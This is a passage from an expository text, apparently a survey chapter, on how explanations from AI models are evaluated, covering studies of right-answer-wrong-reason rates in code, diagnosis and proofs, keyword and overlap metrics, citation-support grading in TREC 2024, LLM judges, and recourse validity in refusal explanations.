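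The two research groups' rates differ mainly because they count different things. Lu and colleagues would pass an explanation that gives the right root cause and adds a false remark about some other function. The experts in the other audit would record the remark. A long explanation also has more chances to fail when every claim counts. If an explanation makes ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false or unverifiable, the chance that at least one fails is

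$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

However, the root-cause rule can be the stricter of the two. An explanation made up entirely of true statements about a harmless part of the code would fail only the comparison with the reference.

The amount of code provided also matters, because a model given only an extract has to assume more and so makes more claims that nobody can check. Lu and colleagues gave the models the functions that call the suspect code, the functions it calls and the relevant type definitions. The root-cause rate is the more useful figure for a programmer who wants to repair the bug, but someone who relies on the explanation to understand the surrounding code needs the other claims to be true too.

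### Diagnoses

A model, like a doctor, can reach the right diagnosis for poor reasons. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that diagnoses simulated patients based on published reports of rare diseases. The model questions the patient, orders tests, consults specialists and names a disease. An automatic evaluator then compares that answer with the reference diagnosis.

Two senior physicians reviewed 200 encounters in which the evaluator had accepted the diagnosis as correct or largely correct. They saw the evidence the model had obtained and its reasoning at each turn, and rated three things from 1 to 5:

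| Criterion | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model interpreted the findings correctly | 79% | 4% |
| It considered reasonable alternatives and revised them as evidence came in | 72% | 5.5% |
| The findings it cited came from information it had actually received | 83% | 6% |

In 134 encounters (67%), the reasoning scored at least 4 on all three criteria. In 18 (9%), it scored 1 or 2 on at least one. The other 48 (24%) had at least one 3 but nothing lower. The reasoning was therefore flawed in 9% of accepted diagnoses, or 33% if a 3 counts as a flaw. The model did worst at revising its ideas, a weakness that is hard to see when the final explanation presents only the evidence for the chosen diagnosis.

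Other medical models may do worse, because the training of this one discouraged shortcuts. For a fully correct diagnosis, the basic reward was

$$0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c}$$

where $c$ is the share of the case's image-based records for which the model had obtained a specialist's report. A model that guessed the disease without any of these reports earned 0.10, and one that obtained a quarter of them earned 0.55. Training that rewards only the diagnosis gives a model no such reason to look at the evidence first.

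### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a final answer is easy to check and experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took 112 problems from four 2025 competitions that grade only the final answer. They asked models for full solutions and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. Judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, then marked each proof correct or incorrect.

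Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini had similar accuracy on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, leaving 59.5% of its answers with a correct proof. The 59.5% may refer to all the problems or only to those o3 answered correctly, but either way, about 30% to 40% of its right answers lacked a valid proof. An evaluator who ranked the models by final answers would have missed this difference. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems, and most common in geometry.

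Some of Gemini's smaller gap could be grading error. Across the whole corpus, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, and wrongly rejecting 5% of valid proofs would produce much of an 8% gap. However, Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements to flaws in the proofs that one judge had missed. This suggests that the judges passed bad proofs more often than they rejected good ones, in which case the true gap is larger. The gap for o3 is too big for grading error to explain.

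An example from elsewhere in the corpus shows how small the flaw can be. DeepSeek-R1 was working on an inequality for positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product is 1:

$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+1} + \frac{b+c}{b+c+1} + \frac{c+a}{c+a+1} \geq 2$$

The inequality is true and every formula in the model's proof looks reasonable, but a single reversed sign makes the proof invalid. The model correctly showed that the left side is at least $3 - S/3$, where $S = a^{1/3} + b^{1/3} + c^{1/3}$, and that $S$ is at least 3. It then concluded that $3 - S/3$ is at least 2, which is backwards, because a larger $S$ makes the expression smaller. With $a = 8$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1/8$, the left side is about 2.32, but the model's argument guarantees only 1.83.

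LLM solutions rarely include a warning about such gaps. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 that included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3.

Their judges could only pass or fail a proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026), in which experts graded university-level proofs, also gives partial credit. In mathematical analysis, models often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but fewer of their proofs reached the pass mark of 0.9 than this average suggests. Many scored around 0.75, a grade for proofs with a sound structure but a few subtle, fatal gaps. Averaging such grades makes the proofs look nearly right, even though each one fails.

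## Scoring the evidence an explanation cites

Evaluators often use an *evidence score*, an automatic score for the facts, passages or code lines an explanation cites, instead of grading every step. The easiest way to compute one is to search the text for expected terms. It takes more work to compare the cited words with words that people have marked as evidence, or to compare each sentence with the source it cites.

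### Searching for expected terms

A *marker check* passes an explanation if it contains words that a good explanation would probably contain. For example, a bank might require every explanation of a suspicious transfer to name a known money-laundering pattern. A program can test this in milliseconds without looking at the bank's records.

Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, audited such a check on AMLworld, a synthetic dataset of bank transactions with true labels. Seven open-weight models received a text description of the accounts and transfers around a transaction. They had to decide whether the transaction was part of a laundering scheme, name the pattern and explain their answer. The audit covered 1,000 outputs. An output passed if it mentioned at least two kinds of network feature, two laundering patterns and two kinds of structural marker, such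 as a cycle of transfers.

| | Passes the check | Fails the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 397 | 73 | 470 |
| Verdict incorrect | 298 | 232 | 530 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Before the check, 47% of the verdicts were correct. Of the 695 outputs that passed, 397 (57%) had a correct verdict, so a person who read only those would still get a wrong verdict 43% of the time. Failing the check was more informative than passing it, since only 24% of the failing outputs had a correct verdict. These figures cover only the yes-or-no verdict, and when Nitarach and colleagues also required the right laundering pattern, 417 of the 760 outputs they could assess passed the marker check but had a wrong answer.

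Much of the ten-point gain probably comes from the sample's 148 empty outputs, which all failed. The scoring treated a missing prediction as "benign", so most of these outputs probably belong to the 235 laundering transactions that the models missed. Only 61 of those 235 passed, and a much simpler check for empty outputs would have caught many of the rest.

The result is far weaker for outputs that called a transaction suspicious. By the paper's counts, the check passed 237 of 295 false accusations (80%) and between 84% and 86% of the 461 correct ones. In this group, passing the check raises the probability of a correct verdict only from 61% to about 62%.

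In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, called a harmless transaction suspicious. Its explanation cited a "dominant hub", repeated amounts, tight timing and a "fan-out / gather-scatter pattern", in which money spreads from one account to many or collects in one account and then spreads. These are the right terms for the subject, but the model had labelled the pattern a "stack", a series of layered transfers, so its explanation did not match its own prediction.

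Eight of the 12 worked examples in the models' prompt each named and illustrated a different laundering pattern, so a model could pass the vocabulary part of the check by repeating two of the names.

However, the audit isn't a good test of how a marker check would do with a capable model and a well-posed question. The prompts had an unfilled placeholder where the transaction's identifier belonged, so they didn't specify which transaction to judge. In 324 of the 3,753 cases in the full evaluation set, the transaction was missing from the description. The models' precision was close to that of a program that flags everything, and even a careful check of the reasons cannot reliably predict verdicts that are nearly random. The researchers also drew up to 35 outputs per model from each of four outcome groups to get enough of each kind, so the 47% and 57% apply only to this sample. The audit does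 show that models can produce fluent, technical explanations even when the prompt doesn't identify what they are supposed to explain.

Nitarach and colleagues also had three LLM judges apply an earlier version of the criteria to the same outputs. The judges and the program agreed fairly well, with group kappas of 0.80 on network features, 0.90 on pattern names and 0.64 on structural markers. But the judges never saw the transactions, so their agreement is about which terms the text contains and gives little evidence of whether those terms are true of the accounts.

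Human raters agreed much less. A language-processing researcher and two anti-money-laundering practitioners, one junior and one senior, rated a separate set of 28 outputs, one for each model and outcome group. All three passed nearly every output on features and pattern names. On structural markers, the researcher passed 54%, the junior practitioner 96% and the senior practitioner 68%, and their kappa was 0.10.

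The raters differed partly because they read the rule differently. The researcher failed outputs that called a laundering transaction harmless, while the practitioners gave credit for the markers whatever the verdict. This explains at most seven of the 12 outputs that separate the researcher from the junior practitioner, because the set included only seven such cases. It doesn't explain why the two practitioners, who read the rule the same way, were eight outputs apart. With only 28 outputs, these figures are rough, but they suggest that "contains the right structural markers" is not a clear enough instruction even for specialists. The raters agreed perfectly on a fourth criterion, whether the conclusion was right, but only because the researchers replaced their ratings with a score from a shared program.

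### Overlap with evidence that people marked

A stricter check compares the words an explanation cites with the words people have marked as evidence. This approach is older than LLM explanations. *ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark that brought together datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, in which annotators marked the snippets that support each answer. It was built for models that select snippets from the input, so their output can be compared directly with the markings. With an LLM's explanation, a program first has to extract the quotations or line numbers.

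Two common overlap scores start from the same counts. Let $C$ be the set of cited words, or *tokens*, and $M$ the set of marked ones. Precision is the share of cited tokens that the annotators marked, and recall here is the share of marked tokens that the explanation cites. *Token F1* combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|C \cap M|}{|C| + |M|}$$

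*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the shared tokens by all tokens that appear in either set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C \cap M|}{|C \cup M|}$$

ERASER counts a cited snippet as a match if its IoU with a marked snippet is at least 0.5, then computes an F1 score from the matches. For a single pair of snippets, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.67. A smaller overlap counts as a miss under the IoU rule but still earns partial credit under token F1.

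As an invented example, suppose a loan file contains the sentence "The applicant missed four payments in the last year and spends more than she earns." A loan officer marks "missed four payments in the last year", which is seven words, as the reason for refusal. Three explanations all reach the correct verdict, "refuse":

| Explanation | Words it cites | Inference | Token F1 | IoU | IoU match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
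| A | "missed four payments" | She may miss more | 0.60 | 0.43 | No |
| B | "spends more than she earns" | She can't afford the loan | 0 | 0 | No |
| C | "missed four payments in the last year" | She has no income | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A is a reasonable explanation that cites three of the seven marked words. It gets a token F1 of 0.60 but does not count as a match. B gives a reason at least as good as the loan officer's but scores zero because nobody marked the words it cites. C's inference is wrong, because the same sentence mentions her earnings, but it gets a perfect score on both measures.

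Annotators can reduce the problem with B by marking every passage that would justify the verdict, but this takes much longer, and they may still miss some. Marking more passages doesn't help with C, because an overlap score doesn't measure what the explanation infers from the words it cites.

Published results suggest that the problem with valid alternatives is common in some tasks. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports ERASER scores for several models that select evidence. On film reviews, a method by Lei and colleagues scored 92.0 out of 100 for its answers, but only 32.2 for token F1 and 1.2 for IoU F1. A review usually contains many signs of whether the critic liked the film, so a model can rely on sentences that the annotators did not mark. The method probably picked scattered words rather than whole passages, since its IoU F1 was so much lower than its token F1.

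The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. On the same reviews, a method by DeYoung and colleagues had a lower token F1 (14.5) but a higher IoU F1 (7.5) than the other method, so an evaluator could favor either one by choosing the measure.

Overlap scores are more useful when only one passage can settle the question. In FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against text, a model that selected a single sentence scored 90.1 for its answers, 73.7 for token F1 and 75.6 for IoU F1. It selected much the same evidence as the human annotators, although it had no access to their markings during training.

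Software vulnerabilities often resemble FEVER in this respect, since the fault usually lies in particular lines. An overlap score could therefore catch some cases that a verdict match misses. In the `sprintf` example from Lu and colleagues, the expert would mark the `strncpy` line, but the explanation identifies a different line as the fault. If the program extracts only the line identified as the fault, the overlap is zero. If it extracts every line mentioned, it also finds the `strncpy` call, which the explanation mentions only favorably. Precision is then 50%, recall 100% and F1 0.67, even though the explanation places the fault in the wrong line. The extraction step therefore has to record the role of each cited line, which already requires some understanding of the text.

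### Similarity to an expert's explanation

If an expert has written out the reasons for a verdict, a program can compare the whole explanation with the expert's text. *MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) did this for a phishing email detector. Separate GPT-4o agents examine an email's text, links and sender information, and another agent, the simplifier, combines their reasons into one plain-language explanation.

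A cybersecurity expert read a subset of the phishing emails and wrote down the warning signs. The researchers compared these notes with the system's explanations using two measures, ROUGE-1 and cosine similarity. ROUGE-1 is the share of the expert's words that also appear in the explanation. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts that are intended to capture their meaning.

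| Explanations from | ROUGE-1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The full system | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| The system without the simplifier | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| A single model reasoning step by step | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Xue and colleagues interpret the higher scores as better alignment with the expert's reasoning, but they call the assessment preliminary. The second row gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. The simplifier only rewrites what the other agents have found, so removing it changes the wording and selection of the reasons but not the analysis behind them. Removing it still changed ROUGE-1 by 0.17, more than the 0.14 difference between the full system and the single model, so the measure depends heavily on style.

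ROUGE-1 is also insensitive to reversals of meaning. If the expert writes "The link leads to an unknown domain" and the explanation reads "No link leads to an unknown domain", six of the expert's seven words match and the score is 0.86. Cosine similarity often stays high too, because the sentences share a topic. Since this version of ROUGE-1 measures only the share of the expert's words that appear in the explanation, adding text cannot lower the score. An explanation that repeated the whole email would match many of the expert's words by accident.

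The expert's list of signs was also incomplete. The system pointed out that one email opened with "Dear Customers" instead of the recipient's name, a sensible clue that Xue and colleagues describe as an addition to the expert's analysis. The clue does not raise the ROUGE-1 score, and a measure that also penalised extra words would count it as an error. The researchers noticed it only by reading the texts.

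Notes from a single expert also can't show whether 0.59 is high or low. Two experts' independent notes on the same emails might well overlap by no more than that. A second expert's notes on even a few dozen emails would provide a baseline for the system's score.

### Whether the cited passage supports the sentence

Evaluators don't need marked evidence or expert notes if they compare each sentence of an explanation with the source it cites. This solves the problem with explanation B, because any passage that justifies the claim is acceptable. It can also catch explanation C, because the loan file doesn't support its claim that the applicant has no income.

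The check depends on the source being correct. In the use-after-free example from Hu and colleagues, an outdated code comment partly supported the model's false explanation. A source may also support an explanation without having influenced the model's decision, which is a question of faithfulness.

Early versions of the check used small specialised models. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested seven automatic scores on 12,681 pairs of a statement and a citation. Human assessors had graded each citation as giving full, partial or no support. In this paper, "faithfulness" means agreement with the cited text, not with the model's actual reasons.

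AutoAIS, a model trained on *natural language inference* (deciding whether one text follows from another), scored best overall. Given a random pair of citations, one fully supporting and one non-supporting, it scores the supporting one higher about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure falls to 82% for full against partial support and to 74% for partial against none.

In one example, the statement is that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page confirms the humidity claim but not the location, so the assessor graded it as partial support. It received 0.95 on one automatic metric, close to full support. Explanations often fail in the same way, when the source confirms a general fact but not the detail the model adds, which is what matters for the verdict.

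### The TREC 2024 study

The largest comparison of an LLM with human assessors on this task comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 track on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) tested systems that search a collection for relevant passages and then have a language model write an answer that cites them. These answers have the same form as an explanation that cites documents, though they do not explain verdicts. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 submissions and 36 topics in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*.

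The assessors and GPT-4o both received one sentence and one cited passage at a time, and chose between three grades:

- **Full support:** the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it.

GPT-4o's prompt suggested checking whether the statement would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. The model had to return a grade without giving reasons.

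To score a whole answer, Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. *Weighted precision* divides the total by the number of citations, and *weighted recall* divides it by the number of sentences. In their example, an answer has three sentences. The first has a partially supporting citation, the second a fully supporting one and the third none:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.5$$

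The difference between weighted precision and weighted recall matters for systems that leave many sentences uncited. Based on human assessments, one submission had a weighted precision of 0.698 but a weighted recall of 0.445.

Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the assessors had the budget to grade only the first. A system could therefore add 19 irrelevant citations to a sentence without lowering its weighted precision, a metric meant to penalise excessive citation. A sentence that needed two passages together for full support could get partial support at best. Averages also hide which sentence failed. If an explanation has ten sentences that each cite a source, and the nine background sentences are fully supported, it scores 0.95 when the sentence giving the reason for the verdict has partial support and 0.90 when that sentence has none.

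For 22 topics, the assessors graded 6,742 pairs from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade for each of 4,165 pairs before giving their own.

From scratch, the assessors and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of the pairs. A shorter version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), gives the full breakdown, as percentages of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
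|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

With these totals, chance alone would give about 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. In 15.1% of all pairs, the assessor chose no support and GPT-4o chose partial support, which was the most common disagreement. AutoAIS also had the most trouble telling these two grades apart. GPT-4o was generally more lenient than the assessors. With the grades scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, it averaged 0.64 over all pairs, compared with their 0.53.

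An evaluator looking for unsupported citations could flag every pair that GPT-4o graded as "none". Measured against the assessors' grades, this would catch only 39% of the unsupported citations, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Flagging every pair that GPT-4o graded below full support would catch 73% of the pairs that the assessors graded below full support, but would also flag 25% of those they graded as fully supported. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to read the extra cases.

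When the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, exact agreement rose from 56% to 72%, and kappa rose to about 0.57. The visible grade may not account for the whole increase, because the two conditions used different topics and the second group of topics may have been easier. GPT-4o's own grades, which the condition could not affect, differed slightly, with 36% "partial" in the first group and 32% in the second. Adjusting the first group's agreement to the second group's mix of GPT-4o grades raises it only to about 57%, so this difference explains very little of the increase. The topics may still have differed in other ways.

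The 72% also isn't independent evidence that GPT-4o is accurate, because people who see a suggested grade may be drawn towards it. A cleaner design would have had different assessors grade the same pairs with and without the suggestion.

GPT-4o and the human judges agreed much more closely on whole systems. In the from-scratch condition, Kendall's tau between their rankings of the 45 submissions was 0.88 for weighted precision and 0.89 for weighted recall. A tau of 0.88 means that GPT-4o reverses about 6% of the pairs of systems. Its leniency doesn't affect the ranking if it is about the same for every system. For single answers, each from one submission on one topic, tau was only 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall, so GPT-4o reverses roughly a quarter of the pairs of answers.

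In the condition with visible grades, tau for whole systems was somewhat lower, at 0.79 and 0.82, even though exact agreement was higher. The drop may be due to the smaller number of topics, which makes a system's average less stable.

### Who was right when they disagreed

GPT-4o and the assessor agreed 56% of the time. To find out who was wrong when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 pairs on which the two had differed, about 15 per topic, and had another person grade them from scratch.

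| Condition | New judge agreed with GPT-4o | New judge agreed with the assessor | New judge agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o's grade visible | 52% | 37% | 11% |

In the from-scratch condition, kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The result favours GPT-4o, but the sample includes only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. Both kappas are therefore far lower than they would be on ordinary pairs, and the assessors' near-zero kappa doesn't mean that they graded at random.

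GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed on 44% of the from-scratch pairs. If the sample is typical of those disagreements, the new judge would agree with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors by 20% of 44%, or roughly 9 percentage points over all pairs. Even if the new judge accepted every grade on which the two had agreed, it would agree with GPT-4o on only about 78% of all pairs and with the assessors on about 70%, so it would reject at least a fifth of GPT-4o's grades.

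The new judge was also a single person with a lenient standard, who graded half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had graded 47% of them as unsupported. Some of the new judge's agreement with GPT-4o may therefore reflect shared leniency rather than more careful reading. Using several judges would have made it easier to tell the two apart.

Thakur and colleagues also had a second LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, grade the disputed pairs. In the from-scratch condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Both LLMs graded about half of the disputed pairs as "partial", far more than either the assessors or the new judge did. The two LLMs might both be right, but they could equally be making the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

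GPT-4o sometimes wrongly treated related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as equivalent. It also overlooked unsupported details at the end of a sentence, and rated sentences as partially supported when the passage only shared their theme. The first two errors are especially relevant to explanations of verdicts, where the whole mistake can be in one wrong term or a final clause.

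Human assessors mostly erred by reading too quickly. In an answer about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, one sentence stated that she and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave those ages, but the assessor chose "no support". For another sentence, about when she began dating Harry Styles, the assessor chose "full support" although the passage did not support it. GPT-4o graded both sentences correctly. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic.

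### Newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may well grade citations better. But the follow-up work from 2026 mainly concerns rankings of systems and includes no agreement rate for individual citations to compare with the 56%.

Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, compared the rankings of several automatic judges with a ranking based on human annotations, using data from a 2025 TREC track in which systems write reports with citations. Their best judge used a small natural language inference model to test whether the first document cited for each passage supported it. Its ranking had a tau of 0.56 with the human-based ranking, compared with 0.64 for the organisers' LLM-based system, Auto-ARGUE. A judge that used an LLM to check reports against a list of expected content reached 0.30, and ranking reports by length reached 0.22.

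These values are lower than the 0.88 from 2024, but comparing them would be unfair because the 2024 ranking measured only citation support, while the newer reference also depended on whether the reports covered the right content. The organisers also gave citations a lot of weight, which favoured a judge that checked only citations. The result is still useful to anyone on a small budget, because the citation check ran on a small open model and beat several judges that used commercial LLMs.

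*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such judges that includes a test of citation support. A judge based on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answers "yes" or "no" to whether each citation supports its sentence. One score is the share of citations that get a "yes". A stricter score counts a sentence as supported only if all its citations get a "yes". If two of a sentence's three citations support it, the first score credits those two citations and the second gives the sentence no credit. Both scores include every citation, unlike the TREC 2024 scores, but neither has a grade for partial support.

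The judge's rankings had taus of 0.47 and 0.45 with the official ones. Auto-ARGUE produced the official scores for citation support, so the taus measure agreement between two LLM judges, not agreement with people. Although both judges used the same prompt for this step and their models were two versions of Llama, they put about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. Farzi and colleagues attribute the differences to the model version and to how each judge combined its answers into a score. An evaluator who changes either one partway through a project can't assume the old and new scores are comparable, even if the prompt stays the same.

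## Language models as judges of explanations

LLM judges can grade a single citation or a whole explanation, and can be asked almost any question about it. This flexibility makes them hard to generalise about, because the same model can agree closely with a trusted standard under one prompt and hardly at all under another. Agreement depends largely on whether the judge has a reference explanation, which question it is given and whose criteria it applies.

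### How to set up a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the case, the explanation, the criteria, a rating scale and a required output format. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) also gave the judge a role, such as manager or end user. In one example, a model predicts that a breast tumour is benign, and the explanation lists the tumour's mean radius and mean texture as the two measurements that mattered most. Acting as an end user, the judge rates the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions and justifies each rating. It gives a 5 for clarity and a 3 for faithfulness.

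Across the study, the judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rank orders) of 0.69 with human ratings. The judge can only rate whether an explanation looks faithful, because the prompt contains the prediction, some of the patient's values and the explanation, but not the workings of the model. The correlation also may not hold for explanations that an LLM writes in prose, since those in the study came from statistical methods that rank or plot input features.

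*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by several LLMs with those of crowd workers on 3,500 prose explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five workers rated each explanation. Most of the LLMs did best when given the human raters' guidelines word for word. Agreement with humans varied by criterion, which a single overall figure would hide. The best correlation with the human majority was 0.93 for whether the explanation contrasts the possible answers and 0.84 for which answer it supports, but only 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information.

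Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters completely. Adding an LLM to two human raters raised their correlation with the five-person majority by about 0.02, to 0.83, while adding a third person raised it to 0.89. The comparison somewhat favours the third person, whose ratings helped determine the majority.

### Judging with a reference explanation

The GPT-5 judge that Lu and colleagues used had a fairly easy task, because it had a reference for every root cause. For the `sprintf` explanation, it only had to detect that one text attributed the fault to `sprintf` and the other to `strncpy`, rather than find the fault in the code.

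The researchers reviewed 400 explanations and disagreed with 3 of the judge's 200 MATCH labels (1.5%) and 18 of its 200 MISMATCH labels (9%). The *macro-averaged accuracy*, which weights both labels equally however common they are, is therefore (98.5% + 91%) / 2, or 94.75%.

Most of the judge's errors were false alarms. If the same rates hold for all 4,560 outputs, about 256 of the 2,846 mismatches were sound and about 26 of the 1,714 matches were flawed. The judge's recall would then be about 99% and its false alarm rate about 13%. The headline figure, the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons, would fall only slightly, from 30.3% to about 29%.

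This validation tests the comparison with the reference, not the reference. If a function has a second vulnerability that the reference omits, a correct explanation of that vulnerability doesn't match the reference, and a human reviewer following the same rule would also call it a mismatch. References are also hard to get outside a benchmark, because a vulnerability that a model has just reported has no public record or fix to build one from.

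An earlier study, *SummExecEdit* by Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), measured how much a reference helps LLMs judge explanations. The researchers used LLMs to insert one factual error into each of about 2,100 summaries and asked other LLMs to explain what was wrong. Two of the researchers graded about 1,200 of these explanations as entirely correct, partially correct or incorrect, with a kappa of 0.81 on the 300 they both graded. Four LLM judges then graded explanations with different material in their prompts. The table shows the correlation between their grades and the human grades.

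| Material given to the judge, besides the explanation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source document and altered summary | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Original and altered summary | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Original and altered summary, reference explanation | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reference explanation only | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

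GPT-4o with only the reference explanation did best. But the two stronger judges got most of the benefit from the original summary, which shows the correct wording, and adding the reference explanation improved their results by at most 0.02. The reference explanation helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much more, and that model did better when given nothing else. For a capable judge, having the right answer in some form may matter most, because it then doesn't have to search a long document for the error.

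Knowing the answer also helps a judge catch the common mistakes in these explanations. Thorat and colleagues found that, of 350 partly or wholly incorrect explanations, 45% cited an unrelated part of the text as the problem, as the `sprintf` explanation did. Another 29% gave the right reason but added irrelevant ones. Without a reference, a judge has to work out which of several plausible objections is the real one.

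These judges are old, but newer work also finds that judging without a reference is hard. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions under written rules, such as policies and contracts. In one example, two explanations give the correct answer, which is to reject a claim. The first cites a missed deadline but leaves out a valid waiver of that deadline. The second accounts for the waiver and gives the correct reason, that the policy doesn't cover the claim. The researchers tested whether 17 existing evaluators, including LLM judges, could tell complete justifications from incomplete ones when the answer was correct.

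*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen good explanation higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best evaluator reached an AUROC of 0.577.

The labels in this test have errors too. They come from an automatic comparison with hidden references. This comparison agreed with human reviewers on 84% of 360 responses, so some of the evaluators' apparent mistakes may be correct judgments. Label errors probably don't explain the whole result, since a scoring model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same kind of labels reached 0.69.

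### Asking whether the reasons are true or whether they help

A judge can answer its question correctly and still pass a harmful explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on US Department of Housing and Urban Development rules. A family applying for public housing has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family from admission.

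Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit and cites the right regulation. But a family that followed this explanation would bring its assets below the limit, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites as reasons, with everything else held fixed, would reverse the decision. The change must not alter the request itself. A student who wants a Pell grant, for instance, doesn't get one by applying for a different kind of aid. For an explanation $e$ of a refused application $x$,

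$$\text{RV}(e) = 1 \iff D(y) = \text{allow for some } y \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only in } \Delta$$

Here $D$ is the decision rule and $\Delta$ is the set of cited facts that the applicant may change without asking for something else.

Under the *hitting-set condition*, an explanation gives recourse exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason for refusal. A reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal, whatever the other facts are. If the explanation cites no changeable fact from some reason, that reason still guarantees refusal however the applicant changes the cited facts. If it cites one from every reason, the remaining facts no longer guarantee refusal, so some new values for the cited facts must lead to approval.

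In the housing case, the two reasons have no fact in common, so the explanation has to mention both the assets and the home. One reason is enough if it shares a fact with each of the others. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have a low income and no guarantor, and also those who have a low income and a short credit history. An applicant who falls under both rules but is told only the first could still avoid both by raising her income.

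To find out how common the problem is, Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that can test every combination of facts. Four control access to software systems, and three determine eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so any one of them was enough. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often real applicants face several reasons for refusal.

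Twenty models then wrote 141,750 explanations of sampled refusals. An LLM extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. The human and LLM extractions led to the same verdict for 95% of the 200 explanations that Arunkumar labelled by hand. Apart from the extraction step, the standard is an exact calculation from the rules and does not depend on expert opinion.

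When several reasons applied, the five frontier models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of refusals, while the smallest open models did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier models averaged 84%. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which may have encouraged models to stop after one reason. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%.

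One check computes whether an explanation cites a reason that the rules triggered. For the smaller open models, it separated explanations with and without recourse well when only one reason applied (AUROC 0.93), but no better than guessing when several did (AUROC 0.49).

Three LLM judges did little better when the question was about correctness. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons. The prompt contained the rules, the facts, the decision and the explanation, and asked for three ratings from 1 to 5:

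- **Correctness:** whether the stated reasons are true of the case under the rules.
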